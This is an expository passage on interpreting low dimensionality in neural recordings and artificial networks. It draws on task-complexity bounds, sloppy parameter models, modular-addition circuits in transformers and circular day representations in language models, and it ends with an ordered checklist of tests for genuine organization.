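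This argument requires a decoder that was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. Otherwise the decoder could contain the whole dataset and need no parameters at all. Boué's formula is short and the same for every dataset, so nearly all the information is in α. When training starts from random weights, the decoder consists of the architecture and the random seeds, and choosing the best of 1,000 seeds adds only about 10 bits. Fine-tuning is different because the decoder includes pretrained weights, 7.6 billion of them in the 13-parameter result.

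### Tasks that vary in few ways

Neuroscientists often find that the activity of a hundred neurons lies mostly along a few directions. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, reviewed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects and found this in nearly all of them. They then worked out the most dimensions the activity could have, given the task.

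Suppose a monkey reaches for a target many times, and the researcher averages each neuron's activity over the reaches. As time passes, the averages trace a path through a space with one axis per neuron. If the reach lasts a time T and the activity takes a time τ to change appreciably, the path can turn into a new dimension only about T/τ times. The direction of the reach limits the activity in a similar way. There are 2π radians of possible directions, and the activity changes appreciably only over some angle Δ. Gao and colleagues combine the two limits into what they call the neural task complexity:

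NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ)

They prove that the linear dimension, measured by the participation ratio, can't exceed this value or the number of neurons. They tested the theory on recordings from two monkeys making reaches of about 600 milliseconds in eight directions:

| Monkey | Neurons | τ | Δ | Bound from the task | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 109 | 126 ms | 1.82 radians | 10.5 | 7.1 |
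| G | 42 | 146 ms | 1.91 radians | 8.6 | 4.6 |

The measured dimensions are far below the number of neurons but much closer to the bound. If the task limits the dimension, recording fewer neurons should make little difference, while shortening the movement should lower it. As predicted, discarding two-thirds of monkey H's neurons or half of monkey G's hardly changed the dimension, and shorter stretches of the reach had proportionally lower dimensions.

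Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity is as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the activity allow. That reading is generous for monkey G, whose measured dimension is only 53% of this upper bound. Comparing the dimension with the bound is still right, because they show that a random smooth surface with no other structure reaches the bound. Activity close to the bound therefore gives no evidence of organization beyond smoothness. A dimension far below both the bound and the number of neurons would need another explanation, such as a circuit that amplifies a few patterns and damps the rest.

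The bound depends on the recordings as well as the task, since τ and Δ come from the recordings. A circuit that responds slowly has a larger τ and so a lower bound. A measured dimension close to the bound may therefore be due partly to the simplicity of the task and partly to the smoothness of the circuit's responses.

More varied behaviour should raise the dimension. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, notes that motor cortex activity does have more dimensions over a broad set of movements than during simple reaching. The results are less clear when there is no set task. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* found that the dimension levelled off as the sample of neurons grew, but it cites recordings from spontaneously behaving mice in which the dimension kept rising.

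This kind of comparison is easier for artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit and choose the inputs. With P different inputs, a layer's linear dimension is at most P. If K variables generate the inputs smoothly, the intrinsic dimension is at most K, because an ordinary layer can't raise it. For example, the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku had an intrinsic dimension of at most 1, because only the count varied.

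### Models with many parameters that hardly matter

Scientists have long used models with far more parameters than their data can determine. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of radioactive decay, where the total signal is a sum of exponentials with unknown rates:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t) + …

When a model's parameters are rates, raising the others can nearly make up for one that is a little too low, so the data constrain some combinations of rates much better than any single rate. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes to the parameters affect the predictions. For a model that fits its data perfectly by least squares, it is essentially the Hessian of the loss. Transtrum and colleagues call the few directions with large eigenvalues "stiff" and the many with tiny eigenvalues "sloppy". They report this pattern in seventeen models from systems biology and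 in many from other fields.

The eigenvalues typically shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next, with no gap between stiff and sloppy. Any count of the directions that matter therefore depends on a cutoff. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, three are above a thousandth of the largest and six are above a millionth. (The learning coefficient, another count of effective parameters, avoids choosing a cutoff by measuring how quickly the volume of the low-loss set shrinks as the allowed loss approaches its minimum.)

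The eigenvalues also depend on the parameters' units. Expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz multiplies its diagonal entry in the matrix by a million, although the predictions stay the same. Transtrum and colleagues therefore also measure the widths of the set of all predictions the model can make. These widths shrink much as the eigenvalues do, so the set resembles a ribbon that is long in one direction, narrower in the next and very thin in the others. For a smooth curve, this happens because fixing a few points leaves little freedom for the points between them.

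Transtrum and colleagues read this as emergent simplicity, writing that "there really is a simpler 'theory' embedded" in the larger model. Part of their explanation is redundancy, because the parameters can compensate for each other. They extract the simpler theory by changing the least important combination of parameters until some of them reach zero or infinity, removing that combination, and repeating. This reduced a model of signalling inside cells from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The small model fits the same data and makes the same predictions, and each of its parameters is an explicit combination of the original ones.

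A small model that describes the system's overall behaviour is much better evidence of simple organization than a list of eigenvalues, because it supplies the variables and the rules. The eigenvalues only suggest that such a reduction might be possible. However, the small model may misrepresent the system's parts. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, point out that real reaction rates don't go to infinity, and that the simpler model works because its other parameters shift to compensate.

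Quinn and colleagues also stress that sloppiness depends on the predictions of interest as well as the model. For example, a biological model stops being sloppy if the experiments measure one parameter at a time. They can explain sloppiness in some classes of model but don't yet have a general explanation. *Causal Geometry* (2020) contrasts the view that emergent simplicity is an objective property of a system with the view that models can only be compared by how well they predict and control the system. Experiments that change a proposed variable are useful on either view.

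The explanation based on smooth, inflexible models does not directly apply to deep networks, because they can fit random labels. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that deep networks follow low-dimensional training paths because of the task instead. They study linear regression on inputs whose variance shrinks by a constant factor from each direction to the next, as it roughly does for images, text and sound. The predictions then follow low-dimensional paths during training, particularly when the starting weights are small compared with the true ones.

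Linear models trained on CIFAR-10 follow paths similar to those of deep networks. A linear model has no hidden layers to organize, so a low-dimensional path is poor evidence of organization inside a deep network.

The inputs may not be the whole explanation either. In their earlier study of 150,000 models, Mao and colleagues also trained networks on artificial inputs that varied equally in every direction. When these networks started with nearly uninformative predictions, ten dimensions still accounted for 87% of the stress, so starting from similar predictions evidently contributes as well.

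### Why a count can't detect organization

Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, distinguishes three kinds of problem. The motion of a single ball on a billiard table is a problem of simplicity because a few variables describe it. When millions of balls collide at random, nobody can follow each one, but statistics can predict averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail per second. Weaver calls this disorganized complexity. In problems of organized complexity, such as the price of wheat or the workings of a gene, many factors depend on each other in ways that averages don't capture.

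The number of variables does not determine whether complexity is organized or disorganized. Weaver imagines lining up the billiard balls parallel to one rail and starting them all on parallel paths at right angles to the row. The balls never collide, and the statistical methods no longer apply, although there are as many balls as before.

A count such as d90 mostly tracks disorder. It is highest for random labels, much lower for real digits, and would presumably be lower still if every image had the same label, a task with nothing to organize. A low d90 is therefore good evidence against a large amount of arbitrary detail, but no range of d90 values indicates organized complexity.

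Disorder can also produce a low intrinsic dimension. Transtrum and colleagues simulate two kinds of particles that move in random steps, one kind drawing its steps from a triangle and the other from a square. The two clouds of particles look different after one step but are practically indistinguishable after many, because the details average out and only the mean and spread of the steps still matter. A few numbers describe the clouds well because the individual steps are disorganized. Similar averaging may happen in wide layers that hold many noisy copies of the same information.

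Even a correct estimate of intrinsic dimension doesn't determine a representation's shape. Perich discusses grid cells, neurons that help rats track their location. The activity of more than 100 of these cells lay mostly in about six linear dimensions, and within those it formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, as theorists had predicted. A torus, a sphere and a flat sheet all have intrinsic dimension 2, so the number alone could not have confirmed the prediction. Position on the torus also gave a very accurate estimate of the rat's physical location.

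### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out both the variables and the rules that a small transformer used for addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It first memorized those pairs, and only much later began to answer the others correctly.

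The trained network represents each number a as an angle wa on a circle, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine to find the angle of the sum. Each possible answer c gets a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On one circle, though, some wrong answer always scores 0.998 when the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k. Each circle favours different wrong answers, so the right one stands out.

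To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the network's outputs. The network got worse only when they removed one of the five frequencies in the account. Removing all the others at once did no harm either. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles and needs little else.

A nearest-neighbour estimator would not have helped find this structure, because a simply organized representation can still produce a high dimension estimate. On ideal circles, the distance between two numbers depends only on how far apart they are modulo 113, so every number has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, one on each side. The ratio of those two distances is always 1, which makes the TwoNN estimate infinite. In a real network, small irregularities would make the estimate finite but probably very high. The linear dimension would be about ten, two for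 each circle, even though a single variable determines all ten coordinates.

Finding the circles is also not enough to identify the rule. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some networks use the rule based on the identity above, while others learn the same kind of circles but average the two points. The average lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the average falls at the centre and gives no information about the sum. The first rule does not have this weakness, so the two rules differ in when the network should be less confident.

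### Moving a day around a circle

Large language models are much harder to understand fully, but researchers can test individual variables. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is".

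The circle itself is weak evidence because there are only seven days. A linear formula fitted to activations with thousands of coordinates can usually place seven points in any arrangement, even one the model doesn't use. The important evidence comes from an intervention in which Engels and colleagues moved the activations at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activations to their average over the prompts. The models tended to answer as if the prompt had named the other day. In early layers, this worked nearly as well as replacing all the activations at that word.

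They also moved the activations in Mistral 7B to points between the days and to different distances from the centre, and recorded which answer the model then gave the highest probability. This is a stricter test than swapping one day for another because it covers the whole arrangement, not just the seven points used to find it.

The experiment gives good evidence that the models use the circle to represent the day, but its explanation of how they add two days is less complete than Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition. The work on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku went further than this experiment by also identifying a rule for combining the variables.

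### Tests in order

To find out whether a low dimension reflects simple organization, it is sensible to begin with the cheap tests, which can only rule out other explanations:

1. **Count the information.** Multiply the number of parameters by their precision, and add whatever the experimenter chose after seeing the data. If the total is enough to store the correct answers one by one, the low count is no evidence of regularity.
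2. **Find the ceiling.** Work out how many dimensions the inputs and the smoothness of the responses allow. A value close to this ceiling needs no further explanation.
3. **Measure a disorganized control.** This could be a network trained on random labels, a random surface with the same smoothness, or a linear model trained on the same data. If the control has an equally low dimension, organization inside the network is not needed to explain it.
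4. **Name the coordinates.** Find variables that someone can calculate from the input without running the network, and check on new inputs that they predict the position of the activations.
5. **State the rule.** It should predict the network's outputs from the variables, including where the network will be unsure or wrong. Two rules that give the same correct answers may differ there.
6. **Intervene.** Change one variable while holding the others fixed, and check that the output changes as the rule predicts. Then replace everything the account leaves out with its average. If performance collapses, the account is missing something the network needs.
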